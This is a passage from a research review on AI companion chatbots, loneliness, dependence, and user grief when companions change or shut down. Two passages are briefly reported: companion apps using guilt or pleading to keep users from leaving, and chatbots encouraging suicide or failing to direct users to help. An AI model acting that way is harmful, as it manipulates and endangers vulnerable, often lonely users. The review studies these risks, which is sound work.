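Most of the evidence on lonely chatbot users comes from people measured only once, a weakness it shares with the television surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months.

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample included 2,149 people, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Their average age was 40, and 49% were men. In each of four surveys, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months. These purposes included regular social conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. This broad definition helps explain why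 26% to 30% reported some social use in each survey, far more than the 4% in Pew's survey who used chatbots for companionship.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the same four months. They also measured it more broadly through people's overall sense of social connection, which changes more slowly.

To find out which came first, researchers can use each survey to predict the next one in both directions. In its simplest form, the method fits two equations:

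later isolation = (*a* × earlier isolation) + (*b* × earlier chatbot use) + error

later chatbot use = (*c* × earlier chatbot use) + (*d* × earlier isolation) + error

The terms with *a* and *c* account for the tendency of isolated people to stay isolated and heavy users to stay heavy users. If *d* is positive, isolated people go on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict. If *b* is positive, heavier users go on to feel more isolated than their earlier isolation would predict, and *b* and *d* can both be positive.

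On the single question, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation four months after that. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that a new habit is unlikely to reshape a person's whole self-image, so its effects are more likely to show up in feelings of isolation than in a stable sense of connection. This is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure than a set of them, and noise can create an effect in this kind of analysis.

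For example, suppose people's true isolation never changes, and it correlates at 0.3 with chatbot use, which has no effect on it. Suppose also that 40% of the variation in answers to the question is noise. Earlier answers then capture only part of a person's true isolation, so chatbot use helps predict later answers. The simple version of the first equation would give a standardised *b* of about 0.10. With only 10% noise, it would give about 0.03. An apparent harmful effect could therefore show up on a single question and shrink on a better measure, even if chatbots had no effect. Methods that compare people with their own average, as the diary study did, largely avoid this particular problem.

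Dropout is another limitation. Only 979 participants (46%) completed all four surveys, and another 466 completed three. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events, such as moving house or a breakup, but something else that changes over time, such as an episode of depression, could still increase both isolation and chatbot use.

Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning that they searched for patterns instead of testing a prediction fixed in advance. This leaves more room for choices that happen to produce a significant result. Two measures were each tested in two directions, giving four results. If none of the four links existed and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear significant about 19% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain three significant results, especially as low connection and isolation both predicted more use. The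 claim that use increases isolation has weaker support because it depends on one question.

Together, the two effects suggest a vicious circle, in which isolation leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more isolation. How quickly isolation would grow depends on the size of both effects. If each standardised effect were 0.1, an extra standard deviation of isolation would lead to 0.1 standard deviations more use four months later, which would add only 0.01 standard deviations to isolation four months after that. Average social use also stayed roughly the same over the year, which counts against rapid escalation in most people. The average could still hide a small group for whom both effects are much larger. The Association for Psychological Science notes that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

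### Use is not the same as a bond

Folk and Dunn found that lonelier people turned to chatbots more, which supports the first half of the compensation hypothesis better than almost anything in the television literature. But the television studies tested whether lonelier people had stronger bonds, and using a chatbot more often is a different outcome. As *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, the same amount of use may be casual enjoyment for one person and a main source of comfort for another.

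Studies that come closer to measuring the bond give less support to the idea that lonely people bond more strongly. Loneliness did not improve predictions of how intense people's romantic relationships with chatbots were. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, lonelier participants did not see Replika as more humanlike, but those who wanted company at the start did. This matches the television research surprisingly well, where a present need for company also mattered and general loneliness did not. However, this result concerns how human the chatbot seemed, not how attached people became.

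Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes looked instead at what predicts loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and negative emotion), the size of a person's social network and problematic chatbot use predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it.

These studies include only people who already use a chatbot or, in the trial, people a researcher assigned to one, which limits what we can learn from them about loneliness. If lonely people are much more likely to install a companion app, most people in a sample of users would be fairly lonely, and the remaining differences in loneliness might be of little use in predicting who bonds most. Loneliness could therefore have a large effect on who becomes a user but almost none on how strongly users bond. The 12-month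 study could detect an effect on who becomes a user because most of its participants did not use chatbots socially at any given time.

Studying only users can also mislead in the opposite direction. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users, who often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. In the 12-month study, people did not use chatbots more after a breakup. Both findings can be true, because the interviews left out everyone who went through a breakup without turning to a chatbot. The larger study may also have included too few breakups to detect an effect.

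### Why loneliness might matter more for AI

An AI companion meets a lonely person's need for company more directly than a television character can, because the person can describe their own evening and get a reply instead of having to find comfort in a story about somebody else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites evidence that talking to an AI companion relieves momentary loneliness more than watching YouTube videos does. If a lonely person feels better after each conversation, they have a reason to start another. The people in Stein's experiment who thought about a character did not have that reason.

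*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* also lists features that may appeal to people who find others difficult: chatbots are available on demand, do not directly judge the user, produce personal replies and let the user set the pace. Availability matters because a passing need for company may last only an hour, and a weekly television series will usually not be on at that time, whereas the user can open an app at once. Over months, someone who is often lonely has more such hours than someone who rarely is, so turning to a companion in those hours could produce a link between lasting loneliness and stronger attachment that had no chance to develop with television.

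If loneliness matters more when a figure is available at any hour, it should matter for influencers and virtual idols as well as for chatbots. Research on these easier-to-reach figures offers limited support. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* found that loneliness was linked to parasocial bonds partly through greater social media use and lower life satisfaction. *Physical activity and adolescents' parasocial relationships with virtual idols* found that more active adolescents had weaker bonds with virtual idols, and that lower loneliness accounted for part of the association. Both studies are correlational, and their results are consistent with the prediction, but two studies do not outweigh 120.

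A more mundane explanation is that researchers measured different things. Nearly everybody watches television, so audience researchers had little reason to study who starts watching. They compared the strength of bonds among people who all had a favourite character. Chatbot researchers can still compare users with non-users, and the link with loneliness is clearest in those comparisons.

The contrast is smaller when similar measures are compared. In Murray's survey of undergraduates, those who felt more disconnected spent somewhat more time with favourite shows, books and celebrities in a typical week (*r* = 0.19, or about 4% shared variation). Loneliness may always have had a weak effect on how much television people watched, even though it did not predict how strongly they bonded with the people on it.

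The difference between lasting and passing loneliness cannot fully explain the contrast either. In the 12-month study, the slow-changing measure of social connection predicted later chatbot use, which it should not have done if only passing needs drove people to chatbots. The most reasonable reading is that lasting loneliness makes people more likely to turn to AI for company, while the need they feel at the time does more to shape how they see the chatbot once they are talking to it. A direct test would measure both kinds of loneliness in people who have not yet used a companion, then track the bond itself after they start.

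### A verdict on each personal predictor

| Predictor | Bonds with media figures | AI companions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting loneliness | No significant link with bond strength | Predicts more social use later, but not more intense romantic bonds | Helps predict who turns to AI; not shown to predict who bonds most |
| Passing need for company | Clear correlation with parasocial responses | Went with seeing Replika as more humanlike | Likely to transfer, but attachment itself is untested |
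| Recent rejection | Slightly more time with favourites, only after more contact than usual | No matching diary evidence | Untested |
| Attachment anxiety | Stronger bonds | Goes with attachment to AI and problematic use in surveys | Probably transfers, though what came first is unknown |
| Attachment avoidance | No consistent link | More intense romantic bonds in one survey | May matter more for AI than it did for television |

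## When attachment becomes dependence or harm

Loneliness and attachment anxiety help predict who turns to an AI companion and perhaps who feels close to one, but a close bond can help or harm the person. Audience researchers have looked for bad outcomes mainly among people preoccupied with a celebrity and followers of social media influencers. Their work can now be compared with some month-long trials and a few longer surveys on AI companions.

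### Celebrity worship

The best-known account of how a parasocial bond goes wrong is the absorption-addiction model, which the psychologist Lynn McCutcheon and colleagues proposed in 2002 along with a questionnaire on celebrity worship. In this model, someone with a weak sense of identity finds a stronger one by becoming absorbed in a celebrity's life. The satisfaction then wears off, as a drug's effect does when the user builds up tolerance. To regain it, the person has to feel even closer to the celebrity and may do increasingly extreme things to feel that way.

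Researchers who use the questionnaire usually distinguish three levels. At the entertainment-social level, fans enjoy following the celebrity and talking about them with friends. At the intense-personal level, they think about the celebrity even when they don't want to, and may feel they share a special bond with them. At the borderline-pathological level, they agree, for example, that they would break the law if the celebrity asked. Surveys have linked anxiety and depression more consistently to the intense-personal level than to the entertainment-social level.

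The model describes people getting worse over time, so testing it requires follow-up studies, and there are few. In one, Maltby and Day (2011) asked young adults about a celebrity whose body they admired, then found out who had cosmetic surgery in the next eight months. Those with an intense-personal attachment were more likely to have had it, even after the researchers accounted for other known predictors. This is better evidence than another questionnaire because the attachment came before the surgery, and surgery is a serious real-life decision. But the study did not test whether fans move from one level to the next or whether a weak identity starts the process, and cosmetic surgery is not necessarily harmful.

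If the model applies to AI companions, users who are absorbed in a companion should fare worse than users who merely enjoy it, and some should want more contact even as they enjoy it less. More contact would also be easier to get, because a companion user only has to keep typing, while a fan who wants to feel closer to a singer has to find another concert or interview.

### Influencers: more well-being and more problematic use

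The evidence on influencers is broader. Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, pooled 52 results from 17 studies in a meta-analysis. "Parasocial engagement" is their term for parasocial interactions and relationships together. Stronger engagement went with good outcomes and with bad ones:

| Outcome | Pooled correlation | Shared variation |
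|---|---|---|
| All positive outcomes | 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.55) | 14% |
| Well-being | 0.42 | 18% |
| All negative outcomes | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.38) | 6% |
| Social media addiction | 0.33 | 11% |

The two halves of the table do not conflict. A student may enjoy a favourite YouTuber and also lose sleep watching the videos. But someone who watches that YouTuber for hours a day will probably score higher on both a bonding scale and a YouTube addiction questionnaire, so part of the 0.33 may reflect heavy viewing.

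None of the 17 studies tracked people to see whether a bond came before a problem. Fourteen were cross-sectional surveys, two combined a survey with another method, and one was an experiment on envy. People who already have trouble controlling their social media use may see more of an influencer and bond more strongly as a result.

The correlation was larger among adolescents (0.44), but this does not necessarily mean that they come to more harm, because Li, Liu and Liu combined good and bad outcomes into a single figure when comparing groups. The result for adolescents may partly reflect greater well-being. The same problem affects their finding that parasocial interaction was more strongly linked to outcomes (0.56) than parasocial relationships were (0.22).

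### What a month of chatbot use does

Experiments with chatbots can avoid some of these problems. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

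Neither the assigned mode nor the assigned topic had a significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever group they were in.

The researchers randomised how people talked to the chatbot but not how much, so we can't conclude that heavy use caused the harm. Participants chose how much to use it, and their reasons for using it more may also have affected how they felt. For example, if a bad month raises a person's loneliness by half a point, and half of the heaviest users have one compared with a tenth of the lightest, the heaviest users would finish 0.2 points lonelier on average (0.25 minus 0.05) even if the conversations had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would not remove this difference if the bad months began later.

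The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether a month of ChatGPT was better or worse than none. A trial that encouraged randomly chosen people to chat for longer would test the effects of heavy use better, though an ethics committee might hesitate to approve it if the researchers expected harm.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to measuring how dependence begins. They altered a language model to behave more warmly and personally or more coldly and formally. Then 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers wanted to know whether "wanting" diverged from "liking", as it does in some addictions, when people keep seeking an experience that they enjoy less and less.

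In the first session, participants on average rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to about four points. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. These results are close to what the absorption-addiction model would predict, although the changes were small and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

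Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether wanting and liking had gone up or down:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more and liked it less as showing signs of dependency. About a quarter of participants would fall into this group if both trends were random and unrelated, which makes the figure less alarming. The classification also does not show that these people could not control their use or that it damaged their lives.

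The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into the dependency group. The figure was one in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. Companion apps usually combine warmth with emotional conversation, so the second figure is more relevant to them.

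After four weeks, the warm versions of the AI had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional-topics group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the gap between the topic groups reflects a missed benefit more than a direct harm.

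### Preferring the chatbot to people

Surveys of companion users can cover people whose bonds are already strong. Fröbel, Louis and Kenning (2026), in *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*, surveyed 280 users of Replika and 274 users of Character.AI. They studied what they call a parasocial preference, in which good experiences with a chatbot lead a person to favour the relationship with it over other relationships. They borrowed a model from research on problematic internet use, which suggests the following sequence:

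preference for the chatbot → poor control over using it → use that damages the person's life

The answers in both samples were consistent with both links, and the second link was stronger among lonelier users. Loneliness has not been shown to predict how strongly people bond with a companion, but it may make a loss of control more harmful, perhaps because a lonely person has fewer people to interrupt a long session.

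People who preferred the chatbot also used it more to improve their mood. Contrary to the model, this use did not significantly predict poor control once the researchers accounted for that preference. Turning to a companion for comfort after a bad day may therefore be a poor warning sign, and wanting it instead of people may be a better one.

Fröbel and colleagues report coefficients of 0.88 for Replika users and 0.95 for Character.AI users for the link between preference for the chatbot and poor control of its use. If these were standardised, preference alone would explain at least 77% and 90% of the variation in poor control, yet the full models explained only 56% and 55%. The coefficients may be in the questionnaires' original units, or there may be an error. Even 55% is a lot, and some of it may come from asking similar questions twice. Participants answered all the questions at one time,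 so they may have come to prefer the chatbot after losing control of their use.

### How companion users are doing

A larger study examined the general well-being of people who use chatbots for companionship. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the users surveyed, 237 also donated their chat histories.

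People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, whether the researchers identified companionship use from the main reason people gave for using chatbots (an estimate of −0.48), their descriptions of the relationship (−0.32) or the chats themselves (−0.27). The link seemed stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more, but only when the researchers went by the main reason people gave.

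By contrast, people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being in the two analyses that relied on survey answers. This link did not appear in the analysis of chat histories. According to the supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, only one of the seven questions used to measure intensity was about time spent chatting. Others were about whether people were proud to say they used chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. People who are proud of using chatbots and would miss them probably enjoy using them, so the positive result may have little to do with hours of use.

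As in the research on celebrities and influencers, strong engagement can go with well-being, while a more personal kind of involvement goes with feeling worse. The direction of cause is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who already feel bad may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to use it intensively. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore goes further than a survey of this kind can support.

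Chatbot companionship did not appear to make up for having few friends either. People with small social networks had lower well-being than people with larger ones, and the gap was about the same among those who used chatbots for companionship as among those who didn't. If chatbots were a good substitute for friends, the gap should have been smaller among the users.

In *Living with AI Companions*, the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Intensive use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up, and intensive users at that point spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

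That path is weaker evidence than a year-long study might suggest, because the researchers measured the last three parts of it, later chatbot use, time with people and well-being, in the same survey. Someone whose closest friend had moved away that spring might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more, all for the same reason. The effect was also tiny. More intensive use went with less time in company (−0.17), and more time in company went with higher well-being (0.14), which gives:

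−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. A few people could have larger effects than this average, but it gives no reason to expect serious decline in most. About a quarter of the people in the study (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI. If companionship use commonly led to dependence, people who used it for companionship at the start should have been less likely to stop, but they were not. The study has no data on how the 743 people it failed to reach had fared.

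### Evidence that companions help

Some studies have found clear benefits, at least in the short term. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues as evidence that even limited use of an AI companion reduces loneliness. The longest of these experiments lasted a week. These experiments are good evidence that a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that day. In Stein's experiment, thinking about a favourite character did not have that effect.

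Some evidence also points to longer relief. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a study of severely lonely college students in China. Those who talked to Replika became less lonely over one, three and five months, and improved more than a comparison group. Few other studies have focused on severely lonely people, who have the most room to improve. However, the students knew whether they were getting a chatbot, and people who expect help often report feeling better.

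Other results are closer to neutral. In PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void*, students tended to start supportive conversations with a chatbot when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. Those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier. Feeling that the chatbot was a friend did not predict use, so many of them were probably using it to cope. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant harm or benefit to social health after three weeks with Replika. The 12-month survey that Hedrih reported on found more emotional isolation after heavier use, but on only one of its two measures.

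AI companions can improve mood in the short term without bringing lasting benefit. In Kirk's trial, warm versions of the AI improved people's mood more than cold ones did, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the improvement faded over the month and did not lead to better mental health. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews with an analysis of social media posts from companion users. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that the effects depended heavily on context and that what feels good now may not help in the long run.

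Liu and colleagues also sorted users into seven profiles and found that similar habits could go with greater social confidence in one group and a risk of further isolation in another. Longer sessions were linked to loneliness mainly through problematic use, so a long conversation may be harmless for someone who can easily stop.

### Deaths, lawsuits and children

The most serious claims about AI companions concern suicide, and most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court dockets and the websites of state attorneys general up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

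Moen identifies one substantive ruling, from 20 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The plaintiff's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using Character.AI heavily. The judge let most of the mother's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Because a judge deciding whether a case can proceed assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, the ruling established that a company might have to answer such a claim in court, not that the chatbot caused the death.

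That question never reached a jury because Character.AI settled with families, and those cases ended in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported the company's bankruptcy that month, after lawsuits over the deaths of several minors and trouble earning revenue. A company may settle because it fears losing, or only to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

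The claims against OpenAI are still allegations. Florida has sued the company, and other states followed on 14 October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a claim by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death. Harm can occur without much attachment, so a death after chatbot use is not always evidence about attachment.

Regulators' findings have mostly concerned matters other than dependence or harm from attachment. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it lacked effective age checks. The lack of effective checks doesn't show how the app affected the children who used it.

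It would be a mistake to take the modest results of surveys and trials as evidence that severe harm doesn't happen. Those studies are far too small to detect it. When a study of *n* people records no cases of something, a common rule puts the highest rate still compatible with that result at about:

3 ÷ *n*

A trial the size of Fang's with no deaths could rule out only a risk of death above about 1 in 330 over the four weeks. Character.AI reported more than 20 million users in 2024. If the app contributed to the death of one user in 100,000, about 200 people would die, but researchers would need to follow some 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Trials also tend to exclude people at high risk and monitor the others closely, as Kirk's team did, and follow-up surveys miss people who have died.

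Chat records from individual cases can show that a chatbot encouraged suicide or did not direct someone to help, which may be a serious failure regardless of the outcome. But they cannot show how many of these deaths would have happened anyway. Among 20 million chatbot users with a yearly suicide rate of 10 in 100,000, about 2,000 would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have used a chatbot shortly beforehand. To estimate the effect of chatbots, researchers would need to link records of use to health records in very large groups, and compare people who died or were hospitalised with similar people who had neither outcome.

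In the donated Character.AI chats, about 18% of conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves touched on suicidal thoughts, although some may have been role-play. Such conversations are common enough that even if a chatbot seldom responds badly, it has many chances to do so.

Much less is known about children. Fang, Kirk, Liu and Zhang all studied adults, so the best evidence on dependence excludes the age group involved in many of the lawsuits. Research on influencers has included younger people. One Spanish study in the meta-analysis asked 800 children aged 8 to 16 about psychological discomfort, problematic use and whether they copied dangerous behaviour. Asking one group of children similar questions about chatbots several times would fill part of the gap.

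### Telling dependence from attachment

Two statements in the supplement to the Character.AI study illustrate the difference between attachment and dependence. On a seven-point scale, users gave an average of 5.0 to the statement that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, which describes an attachment most people would also feel to a favourite café. They gave only 3.6 to the statement that they felt out of touch when they hadn't used one for a while, which is closer to dependence, though mild.

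Loss of control is a more serious sign. Someone who means to stop at midnight but is still typing at three, several nights a week, has a problem that someone who spends the same number of hours in planned conversations does not. Some apps use guilt or pleading to delay users who say goodbye, so a single long session may be due more to the app's design than to the user's lack of control.

Another sign is that the person wants to talk to the companion more but enjoys it less. Kirk's team looked for this pattern, which would be unusual in a healthy friendship. A third sign is that the companion has begun to replace people, as when the user cancels plans to be with it or stops telling friends things. Having few friends to begin with is different, since the companion may be filling time that was already empty.

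Distress after a day without the app is a better sign of dependence or harm than closeness, comfort or daily use, which are poor signs on their own. But because companions are nearly always available, many users will not know how they would cope without one until they have to.

| Possible predictor of harm | Bonds with media figures | AI companions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong bond | Goes with well-being and with problematic social media use | Intensive use went with higher well-being in one large survey | Poor predictor of harm by itself |
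| Absorption, or preferring the figure to people | Intense-personal worship goes with anxiety and depression | Preferring the chatbot went with poor control in two surveys | Probably transfers, though what came first is unknown |
| Wanting more while enjoying less | Expected by the absorption-addiction model, but hardly tested | Somewhat more common with a warm AI in one trial | Promising early sign; not yet tied to lasting harm |
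| Heavy use | Hard to separate from the bond | People who chose to use ChatGPT more fared worse | Warning sign, not an established cause |
| Use mainly for companionship | No direct equivalent | Went with lower well-being on three measures | Consistent link, direction unknown |
| Loneliness | No significant link with bond strength | Poor control was more closely tied to problematic use in lonely people | May make dependence more damaging |
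| Being under 18 | Stronger links, but with good and bad outcomes combined | Serious allegations and very few long studies | Untested |

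## What happens when the companion changes or disappears

When a company changes an AI companion or shuts it down, users have to cope without it. Audience researchers call the equivalent loss a parasocial breakup, which means both the end of a parasocial relationship, usually because the figure is no longer available, and the distress that follows. Their work predicts that people with stronger bonds will suffer more and that the distress will usually fade. The evidence for the first prediction is much stronger than for the second, both for television characters and for chatbots.

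### How viewers react to losing a character

*Farewell on screen* (Möri, 2024) cites an inventory of sixty years of parasocial research in which only 1% of the articles focused on parasocial breakups. In one of the earliest studies of these breakups, from 2004, Jonathan Cohen asked viewers to imagine that their favourite television character had gone off the air. The viewers expected to feel much as they would after losing a real friend. Those with stronger bonds to the character expected to feel worse, as did those with an anxious attachment style. These were forecasts, and people often overestimate how badly a future loss will affect them.

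Eyal and Cohen (2006) studied a real loss, the end of the comedy *Friends*. Viewers with stronger bonds were again more distressed, and so were lonely viewers, however strong their bond. Möri reports that Eyal and Cohen concluded that loneliness matters more when a parasocial relationship ends than when it forms. That would fit the weak link between loneliness and bond strength in the rest of the television research.

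Streaming has made endings less clear, because viewers often finish a season without knowing whether there will be another. Möri therefore compared temporary, uncertain and definite breakups. In the first of two studies, she surveyed viewers of *Emily in Paris*, *Bridgerton* and *Peaky Blinders* in the weeks before a new season, when they knew the characters would return. She then surveyed other viewers after the new season came out, when the future of the first two series was uncertain and *Peaky Blinders* had ended.

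People with stronger bonds reported more distress in all three situations, but average distress was low, between 1.5 and 2.3 on a five-point scale. Loneliness strengthened the link between bond and distress only during temporary breaks. This difference is weak evidence that the kind of ending matters, because the analysis of temporary breaks included 244 people, the other two included only 64 and 92, and the three estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. Viewers awaiting a new season had also had about a year or more to adjust to the end of the last one, so their distress may already have faded.

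The most direct evidence that distress fades comes from MacNeill's study, in which students reported modest distress when they stopped watching a series and slightly less over the next two weeks. Students who felt similar or attracted to the character were more distressed, but their distress did not fade at a noticeably different rate. The students had not chosen the series, so the result may be a poor guide to how someone reacts to losing a favourite character of ten years.

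If AI companions work the same way, most users should feel mild distress when a companion changes or disappears, the most attached should feel much more, and the distress should begin to ease within weeks.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023.

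Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Much of this increase came from people posting more overall, as total posts rose from 93 a day to 374. The negative share also rose, from about 25% to about 38%. Had it stayed the same, there would have been about 92 negative posts a day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, such as feeling alone or wanting to die, rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

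De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, users attributed their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in the other 40, to losing it altogether. Upset users had more reason to post than users who didn't mind, so we can't tell from any of these figures what share of users grieved.

In a survey from the same paper, 120 Replika users rated how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. Their expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app or car, but to be no more disappointed by losing it. This suggests that they saw Replika as more than a useful product. However, Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the company's official channels, so they were probably fonder of it than the average user.

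De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a change of personality causes such reactions by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. They randomly assigned participants to a version in which the companion stayed the same or one in which it turned cold and rejected their company. Some participants in each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows average mourning on a 100-point scale.

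| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back made a cold companion easier to bear, but people still expected to mourn far more than if the companion had not changed. The option slightly increased mourning among people whose companion had stayed the same, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

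Improving a companion could also hurt its users. In a similar experiment, imagined mourning rose from 14 to 40 when an update let the companion talk to thousands more people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. It rose to 21 when the update only made the companion better at understanding language. Like Cohen's viewers, these participants were predicting their feelings.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

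GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and many of its users had never looked for a companion. It had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

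*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from 381 accounts, so a few frequent posters could have shifted the percentages.

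Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The analysis can show only that the two kinds of complaint appeared together, but the argument fits the fact that many posters asked for the right to keep using the old model. Anger at a company and grief for a companion can look alike in a social media post, and parasocial breakup scales measure only the grief.

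A comparison of the Replika and GPT-4o updates offers the best evidence from real losses that stronger bonds bring more distress. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises this work by De Freitas and colleagues, which used Reddit posts. The Replika update produced more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more talk of total loss. Among users of either product, those who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version. In a separate survey, ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any person they were asked about, while Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend.

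The two updates also differed in ways unrelated to the bond. Replika's companions began to refuse sexual advances they had previously welcomed, which some users experienced as rejection. GPT-5 simply had a different manner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares several OpenAI models, reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but concludes that the models' empathy had not changed. If so, users may have been reacting more to an unfamiliar style than to a loss of empathy.

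### Character.AI shuts out minors

In late 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after a teenager's suicide and the lawsuit over it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". The paper examines how people react to losing a companion, using about 800 posts from five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika.

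People who named their companion and spoke of it as a partner or relative tended to describe intense grief, while those who treated it more like a tool mostly complained about poor service. The researchers also found that people who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to repair it. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new chatbot without success and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

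This last contrast is less certain than it sounds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary table lists repeated attempts at repair as the usual response to almost every kind of ending, including those that users saw as a permanent death. The researchers also conclude that people who end the relationship themselves find more closure, yet the table lists repeated repair attempts for them too. Choosing to leave may help, but the loss can still be painful. One married man who had uninstalled his app because it was taking over his thoughts wrote that he felt empty and broken.

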